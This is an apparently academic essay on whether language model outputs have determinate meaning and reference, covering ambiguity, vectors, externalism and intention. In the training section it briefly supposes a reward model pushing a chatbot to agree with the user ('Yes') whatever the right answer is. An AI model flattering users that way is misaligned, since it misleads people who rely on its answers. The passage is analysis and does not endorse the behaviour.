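# Whether Language Model Outputs Have Determinate Meaning, and How Their Errors Should Be Read

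## What would it be for a model's sentence to have one definite meaning?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and then produces new text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Their users read the output as ordinary language, taking its names to stand for people and places and its sentences to be true or false. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether this reading is right. Some hold that the sentences mean what they would mean in a newspaper, and others that they mean nothing. Possibly they mean something, but no fact settles exactly what. A sentence has determinate meaning when the facts fix one interpretation as correct, or a few that differ only trivially. The dispute affects how we should describe a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

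### How a model produces text

The first step cuts text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, each of which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. (Philosophers also use "token" for a single concrete occurrence of a word, which is a different thing.) Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic task as learning a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, writes out how such a distribution breaks into steps:

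P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A system that can compute these probabilities can generate text by computing a probability for every possible next token, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. After "what is the capital of France?" a good model gives "Paris" a high probability.

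These numbers can't be found by counting sequences in a library, because almost every long sequence is new. According to Schüle, a model of ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 could need 10⁵⁰ free parameters, and older statistical models typically used only about three preceding words. Neural networks avoid this problem by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others.

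Each token starts with a generic vector, which the network passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the attention mechanism updates the vector with information from other tokens in the text, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. After several layers, the same word has different vectors in different surroundings; Schüle's example is "play" in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain how training produces this difference for "racket". At first, the vectors for its occurrences differ only by small random amounts. Then the need to predict "serve" or "fault" nearby pushes some of them in one direction, the need to predict "din" or "banging" pushes others elsewhere, and eventually they take on consistent values. The network uses the vectors from the top layer to compute probabilities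 for the next token. A sampling rule then either takes the most probable token every time or draws one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same question can get two different answers.

A model trained only to predict the next token, called a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on curated pairs of prompts and responses, then adjusting it towards responses that human raters rank higher. For the second step they often use a reward model, a learned function that scores texts as the raters would. Stone and Stojnić point out that nothing guarantees that such a function will consistently favour texts that convey any particular proposition. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it is P. A reward for agreeable wording could lead the model to begin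 with "Yes" either way, answering "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right.

In a further training stage, the most advanced models learn to write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. They generate this chain one token at a time, like the rest of their output. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the chain's content and logical validity can be surprisingly uncorrelated with whether the final answer is correct.

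Researchers disagree about how much the later training changes a model. Schüle thinks it mainly controls the output and leaves the model's representation of language largely unchanged. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences can select internal states for their contribution to factual accuracy, which would give those states a function that next-token prediction did not give them.

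### Three things that might have a meaning

Suppose a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain and the output is "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Stone and Stojnić take the example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. At least three things in this example could have a meaning.

One thing that could have a definite meaning is the English sentence itself. By convention, its words have meanings that stay the same from one occasion to the next, and together these determine the condition under which the sentence is true, for example that a certain city is the capital of a certain country. Conventions differ between communities, so the meaning is always relative to a language or a variety of one. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto but may be about a car in London. One can also ask whether the output is an English sentence at all. If a wave happened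 to leave marks in the sand in the shape of "Spain", nobody would have written a word. Stone and Stojnić argue that a model's output does consist of English words, because of how the model selects them and how that process connects to human usage. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that the output has no literal meaning, because models lack the intentions that literal meaning requires.

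What a person means by producing a sentence can differ from what the sentence means. Stone and Stojnić give the example of Dr. X, who wants Mary, the patient in Room 9, to get her medication at six. He points at the room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch stopped an hour ago, at four. The nurse, who gives Jane the medication at seven, has followed the instruction as the doctor uttered it, though he had something else in mind. Similarly, someone who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has uttered a falsehood while meaning something true. The parallel question about Claude is whether the system means, by outputting the string, that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Stone and Stojnić set this question aside as the harder one.

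The internal state that led to the output includes patterns of activity that raised the probability of "Madrid". Engineers call almost any such pattern a representation, but philosophers usually require more. Millière and Buckner require that the pattern reliably carry information about the thing it supposedly represents, and that this information play a part in producing the system's behaviour. A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose flies set off a certain state in a frog's nervous system, and bees occasionally do too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees, and the frog never makes a mistake. Theories of representation therefore appeal to function, meaning what evolution or learning selected the state to detect. The pattern behind "Madrid" might have the function of tracking a city, or only of tracking which words go together, and the output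 sentence would be the same either way.

A symbolic description of the model would use discrete elements, such as MADRID, CAPITAL-OF and SPAIN, and rules for combining them. A subsymbolic description uses numerical activities and connection weights, none of which has to represent a city or any other concept on its own.

### Ways of leaving a meaning open

A word or sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one legitimate interpretation in a language, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) defines the term. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Grammar can also create ambiguity, as in "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", where either Frank or the boy could have the briefcase. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which reading he meant, without departing from literal usage.

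A context-dependent word can have a single meaning and still pick out different things in different settings. "I am hungry" is about whoever says it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example "Malik is quite tall", where Malik is a five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall. The sentence is true if he is compared with boys his age, who average 102 to 109 centimetres (a figure Hattiangadi and Schoubye credit to ChatGPT), but false if he is compared with human beings in general.

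Vagueness remains even when the context is clear. A vague term has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, counting Mary's siblings settles whether "Mary has 11 siblings" is true, but may not settle whether "Mary has many siblings" is. "Tall" depends on context, but even among professional basketball players there is no exact height at which tallness begins, as LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity* notes. Speakers have less power over vagueness than over ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. A sentence can also lack detail without being vague. "I am going to visit one of my sisters" doesn't specify which sister, but its meaning is clear.

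In underdetermination, two accounts both fit all the available evidence, though one may be true and the other false. Detectives who suspected one of two identical twins were sometimes in this position, and they could decide some of these cases once they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Kyle Stanford's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2023) describes the corresponding worry in science, that the phenomena might confirm more than one account of the hidden workings behind them.

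If a sentence's meaning is indeterminate, there is no further fact about its meaning to discover. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that translation is indeterminate in this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, his thesis is that there are always alternative translations, and nothing objective in the world decides between them. Quine applied the point to a speaker's own language too. For example, John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. Whether the prince is now the man in the cobbler's bed depends on whether "same person" means "same body" or "same memories". Either rule fits everything people have said so far, because they have never met a case in which the two diverge. Locke thought the question had an answer. On Quine's view, neither Locke nor his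 opponents are right, because past usage left the matter open.

It can be hard to tell underdetermination from indeterminacy, since inquiry stalls in both cases. One can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage down, though some people assume the question has no answer. Someone who declares a question indeterminate too early will stop looking for evidence that exists.

The Madrid sentence has a determinate meaning even though it leaves several things open. There is also a Madrid in New Mexico, but the question was about Spain, so it is clear which one is meant. The present tense ties the claim to a time. The edge of the city is vague, but readings that place it a street apart differ only trivially, because the sentence is either true on all of them or false on all of them. The sentence would lack a determinate meaning only if rival readings differed more than trivially and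 no fact settled which was right.

### What makes it the same thing again

To interpret "Madrid" as the name of a city, one has to be able to individuate the city, which means treating it as one item, distinct from others and the same on different occasions. What counts as one item depends on what is being counted. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that the same object can count as one deck or as fifty-two cards, so "how many?" has no answer until someone says what to count. A criterion of identity gives the conditions under which a thing met on one occasion is the same as a thing met on another, and it varies with the kind of thing. A city can replace its buildings and its inhabitants and still be the same city. For persons the criterion is disputed, as Locke's prince shows.

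The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* (a sortal is a term for a kind of thing, such as "horse") separates two senses of individuation. In the cognitive sense, it is singling something out in thought, perception or language; in the metaphysical sense, it is whatever makes the thing the individual it is. "Teacher" is enough to pick a woman out in a crowd, but being a teacher is not what makes her the individual she is, since she still exists after she retires. Being able to recognise a thing may not be enough to count things of its kind. Anyone with the concept of a crown can say whether this is the crown they saw yesterday, but the philosopher David Wiggins pointed out that the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite number of crowns on his head.

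We also need a criterion for when two utterances are of the same word. English has two words spelled "racket". Stone and Stojnić trace the word for sporting equipment back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the word for noise to a Middle English imitation of the sound. They hold that two utterances are of the same word if both go back to the same coining. David Kaplan, whose view they oppose, holds that it depends on which word the speaker intends to repeat.

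It is hard to say what counts as a language model having the same concept in two places. The vector for "Madrid" in a question about capitals differs from the vector for "Madrid" in a report on a football match, and having the same concept in both cannot require identical vectors. It might require vectors that are close together, or vectors that have similar effects on what the model outputs next. Until a person who attributes a concept of Madrid to a model has specified how close the vectors must be, or which effects count, it is unclear what would show that the model had kept the concept or switched to another.

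### Why "false" needs an interpretation

A string of letters is true or false only under an interpretation, and more specific criticisms of chatbots' output also depend on its having one. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to include in a letter to a literary agent. It praised lines that, as she pointed out, she had never written. Such plausible but false output is usually called "hallucination". Stone and Stojnić observe that the complaint makes sense only if the output was about her essay, and that anyone who faults a chatbot for hallucinating grants that its better output could refer to real sources and describe them accurately.

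Someone who thinks the outputs mean nothing therefore has to describe the episode differently, perhaps by saying that the model produced text that readers tend to take for a description of the essay. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome, but that doesn't show that the paraphrases are mistaken. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can acquire true beliefs, even knowledge, from text that on their view only seems meaningful.

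Even when everyone agrees that a sentence has a meaning, whether it is true can depend on which meaning it has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment, and her listeners understand her to have said so. What she said is true if they understood her correctly, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false because of what she intended. If a chatbot produced the same sentence as a caption for a photograph of that window, a reader would have to decide which word "bat" was before marking the caption right or wrong, and could not assume that the chatbot had intended either one.

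## Do a model's words refer if nobody intends them?

When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her word "bat" seems to mean the animal rather than the sports equipment because she has the animal in mind. A chatbot that writes the same sentence may have nothing in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the chatbot's sentence has no literal meaning. They argue that what an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the intentions and other attitudes of whoever produces it, and that language models lack attitudes of the right kind. If both premises are true, a model's words refer to nothing and its sentences are neither true nor false.

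### The argument from intention

Ambiguous sentences give the first premise its initial support. Suppose Sita can see that the thing in the window is either an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but can't tell which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it would be very strange for her to say flatly, "A bat is stuck in the window." They infer that a sincere speaker must have one of the two concepts in mind. They allow for a rare exception, in which Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. She can then report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report still gets its content from a speaker's intention, in this case the earlier speaker's.

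Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers picture Maya wearing her own glasses. But if Sita has poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see distant people, the second sentence explains how she saw Maya, and both "she" and "her" refer to Sita. In other contexts, Maya could be wearing Sita's glasses, or Sita could be wearing Maya's. Grammar permits all four readings, and according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, only the speaker's intention can select one. So if a model without such an intention produced these sentences, there would be no fact about whom "she" and "her" refer to.

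The cases so far support a weaker conclusion than intended, because a text with four candidate readings is indeterminate among those four, not meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a general argument. Expressions are only sounds, marks or gestures, and as the philosopher David Lewis pointed out, there are infinitely many possible languages in which the same marks would mean different things. Communities settle on one language by convention, but nothing in a mark itself determines which convention applies. A speaker has to pick out one set of conventions, which requires some belief about what the expression means in the language, some intention to express something with it, and some belief about how others will take it. On this view, intention makes the English dictionary the relevant one, as well as choosing between its two entries for "bat".

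Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, which even a child who has never thought about conventions can have. To have an implicit belief about meaning is to have concepts that correspond one to one to the expressions a speaker understands and that model what those expressions contribute to the truth of sentences. An implicit intention is a connection from such an internal state to behaviour. For example, Sita intends her word to mean the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she spoke.

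Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models fall short even of this because of how models process text. Tokenisers build their vocabulary from frequent letter sequences, so "ee" may get a token when "aa" does not, and tokens often don't match words. The same kind of network can process images, brain scans or proteins, and nothing in its vectors marks the data as language. Models are trained to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model had would be about which tokens go together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast this with a person, Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the station is near the university, and these beliefs lead to her answer. A model, they say, has no memories of the neighbourhood or the train, only stored information about sequences of tokens.

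That last claim doesn't follow from a description of the training task. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that a statistical analysis can recover variables that aren't explicitly recorded in the data. In the standard example, the step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", though nobody labelled the training text for gender. Whether the stored statistics include something that works like a memory of the F train depends on what is inside the model.

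Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why a model's outputs would seem meaningful even if they mean nothing. They say readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent English speaker wrote them. For example, when asked whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot outputs, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Readers take "bat" to mean the animal because the answer is relevant only on that reading, and because they are more likely to learn something from it that way. On this view, the reading is useful, but no fact makes it correct.

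### One vector for "bat", or several

Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to a mammal or to sports equipment, because each token has a single numerical ID. They conclude that even if this vector caused the output, it could not settle which kind of bat the output was about. They are right about the vector at the input, since the model uses the token's ID to look up the same row of a table every time.

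The vectors in later layers are different, because attention mixes in information from the surrounding words. Grindrod describes the result as a weighted sum, with weights based on dot products, a measure of how similar two vectors are. Leaving out the transformations that the network learns to apply to the vectors first, this amounts to

new vector for word i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, with Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

where xⱼ is the vector of word j, and the weight wᵢⱼ grows with the dot product of xᵢ and xⱼ. If "cave" stands near one occurrence of "bat" and "innings" near another, the two sums differ.

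A model's vectors distinguish the senses of "bat" only if they group by sense, because the word gets different vectors even in two sentences about the same animal. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, cite a 2019 study in which Coenen and colleagues found that the vectors for an ambiguous word in BERT, an early transformer model from Google, clustered by sense. Stone and Stojnić rely on the same study and on a 2021 study of BERT by Garí Soler and Apidianaki. For pronouns, Grindrod cites Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), who trained classifiers on BERT's vectors and found that the vectors carry information about which expressions in a text refer to the same thing.

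BERT fills gaps in a text and can use the words on both sides of the gap. Chatbots work from left to right, so their vector for "bat" can draw only on what came earlier. In "The cave was dark, and a bat flew out", the word "cave" comes early enough to help. In a caption that begins "A bat", any information about the sense has to come from the prompt or the photograph. Newer models use the same attention mechanism as BERT and predict text far better, so they very probably separate the common senses of "bat" too. But such a model may not have settled on a sense when it outputs an ambiguous word. The probability of "bat" as the next token combines the chances of continuations about the animal and continuations about the equipment. If the earlier text favours neither, the sampling rule can draw "bat" before anything in the network favours one sense over the other.

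Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore lose one of their reasons for thinking that no state of a model could disambiguate "bat". They define an implicit intention as a connection from a concept-like state to behaviour, and a vector specific to one sense, which raises the probability of "wings" and lowers that of "innings", could at least be part of such a connection. Their other reply, however, is that vectors are themselves open to many interpretations. The evidence on vectors doesn't help settle the question of reference, because two clusters show only that the model treats two uses of "bat" differently. One cluster might be about mammals, or it might only record that some occurrences of "bat" appear near "cave".

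### Inference without the world

Conceptual role semantics, one of the theories of meaning that do not start from reference, holds that a word gets its meaning from the part its concept plays in a person's reasoning or in guiding their actions. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models can acquire meaning of this kind from text, because text contains so much information about how words relate. The theory works best for logical words. For example, the rules for "and" allow one to infer "A and B" from A and B together, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". If a model uses "and" according to these rules, then on this theory it means the same as our "and".

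Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that the theory holds for logical words and that models follow the rules. But they object that the rules define conjunction only if the placeholders A and B stand for things that can be true or false. An electronic AND gate has the same structure. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, but 1 can stand for "bright" or "high voltage" as well as for "true". If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the same gate outputs "false" only when both inputs are false, which is the rule for "or". Similarly, a model's "and" means conjunction only if the strings on either side of it already express propositions.

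This objection defeats any attempt to get the meaning of whole sentences from their inferential structure alone, but inference may still contribute to meaning. The animal sense of "bat" supports the inference to "mammal" and the sports sense does not, so a model that keeps the two patterns of inference apart has a basis for distinguishing the senses. Mandelkern and Linzen think language models are well suited to learning such connections between words.

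They also use Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment to explain why such connections don't fix reference. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid that looks and behaves like water there is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have drawn the same inferences with the word "water", though it referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Conceptual role can give a model's words some meaning, enough to separate one sense from another, but something else has to connect them to the world for their reference to be determinate.

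### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could be about anything if the computer only relates them to other symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (circulated from 2023, published 2026), similarly asks what could make a language model's vector be about something, such as Birmingham, when the network computes its vectors from text and uses them to predict text.

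According to Grindrod, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a state must meet two conditions to refer to something. It needs a causal link that carries information about the thing, and it needs a function that involves the world and that the system acquired through its history. A frog's fly-detecting state meets both. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models meet the first condition. A model is linked to Birmingham through what people have written about the city, but we are also linked to Aristotle through texts and testimony, and we can still think about him.

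The condition about function is harder to meet, because pre-training teaches a model to predict missing words, a task that concerns only relations among words. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that the outputs of such models therefore lack meaning, although Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified his position. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest three ways a model could acquire a function that involves the world. First, it could be trained further on human ratings, when people rate answers for truth. Second, a prompt that includes an example of a completed task can itself set a standard of correctness. Third, in some areas the training text alone may be enough, as when a model learns the rules of a game from many records of play. GPT-4, for example, can play tic-tac-toe without explicit instruction in the rules.

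Grindrod doubts that this works. He thinks a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions stood for nothing would become just as good at predicting the next token, so success at prediction can't show that a state has a function involving the world. He also finds it odd that a relatively minor procedure, such as training on human ratings, should determine whether a state is about something. Pre-training is responsible for most of what impresses us in these models, and GPT-3 did very well on language tasks without further training.

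This second objection is not strong. On theories of this type, a state's content depends on what the state was selected for, and a short period of selection for truth still counts. GPT-3 also predates the training in step-by-step reasoning that the most advanced models now receive. It is harder to say what human ratings select for. People reward answers that they believe, and sometimes answers that merely agree with them. A vector that survives this training might have the function of tracking Birmingham, or of tracking what people say about Birmingham, and the two differ wherever people are wrong. Where the training never penalised a popular mistake, nothing in it would favour one function over the other. Selection during training could therefore give some of a model's states content that involves the world, but that content would be determinate only to the extent that the training distinguished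 between such functions.

### Borrowed names

Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, a student who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in an article that consists of a single sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel, but his message is still a false claim about Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like Luke's message, it would not refer to anyone, because the ants have no such connection to the name.

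Suppose that a model trains on the article and outputs the same sentence. It has no experience of Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, but neither could Luke. Many sceptics reason that models receive only strings of symbols, which do not by themselves determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories of referential use, which can ground reference even if the user has no access to them. They do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the chain running through the model is of the right kind, and they count the model's apparently ordinary use of language as some evidence that it is.

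In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch defends the stronger conclusion that many expressions in model outputs refer, and refer to the same things as when we use them. He claims this at least for proper names and for a much wider class of words he calls paradigm terms. In his view, training sustains reference, so the output inherits it from the people who wrote the training text. A random letter generator that happened to produce "Kripke was a philosopher" would inherit no reference. Koch assumes that models have no mental states like ours, but argues that externalism requires no intention that they would therefore lack.

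Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a machine can preserve meaning. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning because the copier preserves Carson's text. They deny that a language model preserves meaning in this way. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its members had produced text with the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on it would have learned the same weights and would give the same outputs. They conclude that a model responds only to non-semantic stand-ins for meaning.

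An externalist can accept the thought experiment and draw a different conclusion. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth could be alike in every respect that mattered to their use of "water" and still refer to different liquids, because their words had different histories. Likewise, if two models with identical weights had different histories, one could output an English word and the other an English* word. The thought experiment shows that the weights alone don't determine what the output means, and externalists never claimed that they do.

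If inheritance works, the model's "Peano" has as definite a reference as anyone else's. Names that many people share are more difficult. Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only one vector for "Muhammad", a name shared by millions of people. On the proposal, if a famous boxer is the dominant source for that name, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. The evidence on later layers weakens this example, since the name need not have the same vector in a bank's chat window as in a boxing report. But the bank's customer probably doesn't appear in the training text. If the output refers to him, the causal chain must run through the bank's records or what he typed, so a theory of inherited reference has to cover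 the prompt as well as the training.

### What a borrower has to intend

The externalist Saul Kripke held that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Their use of the name is causally connected to its use for the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark. If models can't have the intention Kripke required, the names in their output don't inherit reference from earlier speakers' use.

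Mandelkern and Linzen respond by asking how demanding the intention is. It is plausibly an implicit intention to go along with the word's history in one's community, which young children can have even though they could not describe it. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have the implicit intention, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. They also describe Izzy, a man isolated at birth whose only contact with the world is a screen for exchanging text. They expect most people would agree that Izzy could use "Peano" to refer to Peano. His case is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but weaker evidence about intentions, because Izzy is human and presumably has them.

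Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an intention to go along with the community is too general to settle what a word refers to. Someone who intends to speak as other English speakers do must still mean one kind of bat when they say "bat". This is right about "bat" and "she", whose conventional meaning leaves several candidates. The argument is weaker for "Peano" in Luke's message, because the history of the name leads to one man.

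In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in *Computational Linguistics*, Gary Ostertag argues that without such intentions, a word's history is not enough to ground its reference. He begins with the idea that we explain why two cases turned out differently by citing a difference between them. Only people with untreated syphilis can get paresis, so a good answer to why John developed it when José and Maryan did not is that John had untreated syphilis and they didn't. The history of "water" answers one question of this sort, which is why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ. H₂O figures in the word's history on Earth, and XYZ doesn't.

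The history of the word "water" can't explain why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. H₂O contains oxygen, so whenever people have used the word in the presence of H₂O, they have also used it in the presence of oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether it would help to say that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who supposedly use "water" only around pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water. An externalist could restrict the deference to chemists' scientific communications, but would then have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to just the right class of uses, without mentioning those speakers' beliefs or abilities. Usage varies even in the laboratory. A chemist who wants more warm water for a water bath will accept the normal mixture of isotopes, but one running a study sensitive to isotopes may not.

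The oxygen problem applies to people as much as to machines. Causal history alone leaves the reference of "water" partly open, yet the word refers to H₂O in English, so something else must have excluded oxygen. Presumably it had to do with what speakers believed and could distinguish. But the problem concerns how a word first acquires its reference. If English speakers excluded oxygen long ago, a model that inherits the word from them doesn't have to exclude it again, just as Luke doesn't have to name Peano again. Whether a model can inherit the word's reference depends on whether Kripke was right about borrowers. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have referential intentions or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

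### Whether the designers can supply the intention

A sign at a railway station can announce a delay even though nobody wrote the announcement. Stone and Stojnić explain that engineers have traditionally built such systems to put specific data into words by rules they chose, and that the meaning of the text derives from this design. They cite Nickel, and Green and Michel, for the view that these systems can speak as proxies for the people who develop and deploy them. The designers don't need to have every reader in mind. A bank's form letter uses "you" for a customer no designer has met, and a billboard reading "Jesus loves you" addresses every driver who passes. In such cases, design can produce a determinate meaning. Anyone unsure what "delayed" meant on the sign could look up the condition in the program.

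Chatbots generally have no such data to put into words, and no model of grammar that pairs forms with contents. When ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" in a reply to Amanda Guinzburg, no engineer had decided that it should refer to her essays or chosen those words to do so. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the content of a chatbot's text cannot come from the intentions of the chatbot's designers.

The designers' intentions might still give the output some meaning. Companies that build chatbots for English speakers intend the output to be English and expect users to read it that way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye maintain that an intention has to make English conventions the relevant ones, and perhaps this general intention is enough. English would then limit what the output could mean, but the designers' intention would not narrow it any further. For example, it can't determine whether "bat" means an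 animal or a piece of sports equipment in a caption that no engineer will ever see.

### Convention and mechanism

Stone and Stojnić reject the premise that meaning requires intention, for people as well as for language models. They cite psychological models of speech errors, in which a speaker begins with a message whose concepts activate entries in a mental dictionary. The activation spreads to related entries. The most active entry is selected and controls the later stages that determine the grammatical form, the sounds and the movements of the mouth. A speaker who is aiming for "tennis racket" can therefore say "tennis bat", because the entries for "racket" and "bat" are related, and so utter "bat" without intending to. According to Stone and Stojnić, the word someone utters depends on which entry was selected, and the word has its conventional meaning.

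Their theory agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's that Sita's sentence is false when she mistakes sports equipment for an animal. She intended the animal and also selected the entry for it, and either fact would make her sentence false, so the case can't decide between the theories. Intention and selection differ when a speaker means to say "cats" but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. The speaker then says something false about rats, as one would expect if selection determines the word. In another of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. A nurse who then carries out a test on a patient can fairly claim to have followed instructions, and was right to think the message had a meaning.

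They also explain the aardvark case without Kripke's condition. Rather than giving the emperor's name a new reference, the aardvark's owner has coined a second name with the same spelling, just as English has two words spelled "racket". That is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the pet in its second. Other people pick up either name as a separate entry, and the entry they then select determines whom they are talking about.

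Stone and Stojnić argue that training gives models something like these entries when it pushes the vectors for the two words "racket" apart. It doesn't matter that tokens often don't line up with words, because speech isn't divided into words either. "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, and the listener has to infer where the words begin. A model only needs to produce output that conforms to our conventions; it doesn't need to take part in them. We count a chess program's output as a chess move, even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

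A newly invented name tests the account, since it has no history to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 rename a historical figure and describe him. It described a "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, helped to run the Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the name could refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who writes a similar text, meaning to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but getting the facts wrong. They hold that the text would still be about Robespierre. Some readers may say instead that the friend has written falsehoods about Barras, much as Luke did about Peano. On that view, a new name in a model's output would still need an intention behind it to refer.

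Pronouns require a further theory, because the convention for "she" does not specify a person. Stone and Stojnić hold that linguistic rules determine which candidate is most prominent, partly through how one clause relates to the next. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence describes two similar events. As evidence that listeners follow such rules rather than just working out whom the speaker probably meant, Stone and Stojnić cite Andrew Kehler's example, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Thatcher is the only woman mentioned, and the sentence would make good sense if "her" meant Thatcher. Yet people judge that the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. The parallel between the clauses seems to force this reading, as a rule of grammar would, even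 though a more sensible one is available.

On this theory, "she" refers to Sita if the second sentence explains how she could see so far, and may refer to Maya if it describes what Sita saw. Each connection between the sentences selects a reading, but something must determine which connection the speaker produced. In people, the process that builds the sentence might do this. For models, Stone and Stojnić cite evidence about how word senses and their grammatical patterns are selected, which doesn't yet show that a model selects a connection between sentences. On their theory, an output has a determinate meaning when the model's processing selects a particular word and a particular connection. Otherwise, the output is still English but remains ambiguous.

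### Consumers of names and the functions of words

Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks philosophers have been applying the wrong kind of theory to models, one that explains how mental states come to be about things. In his view, a model can rely on a system that already has meaning, just as a speaker of a language can. He takes from Emma Borg the point that intentions may have been necessary to set up the conventions of English without being necessary every time someone follows one.

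For names, Grindrod adapts a theory by Gareth Evans. Each name has a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. Producers of the practice deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information. Consumers only store and draw on it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the full sense. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers. Studies of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 found that such models can do fairly well at classifying names without special training, for example by identifying Barbara as a person and the NHS as an organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS". His account concedes to the sceptics that models never become producers and so depend on people who deal with the things themselves, but it still treats their outputs as meaningful.

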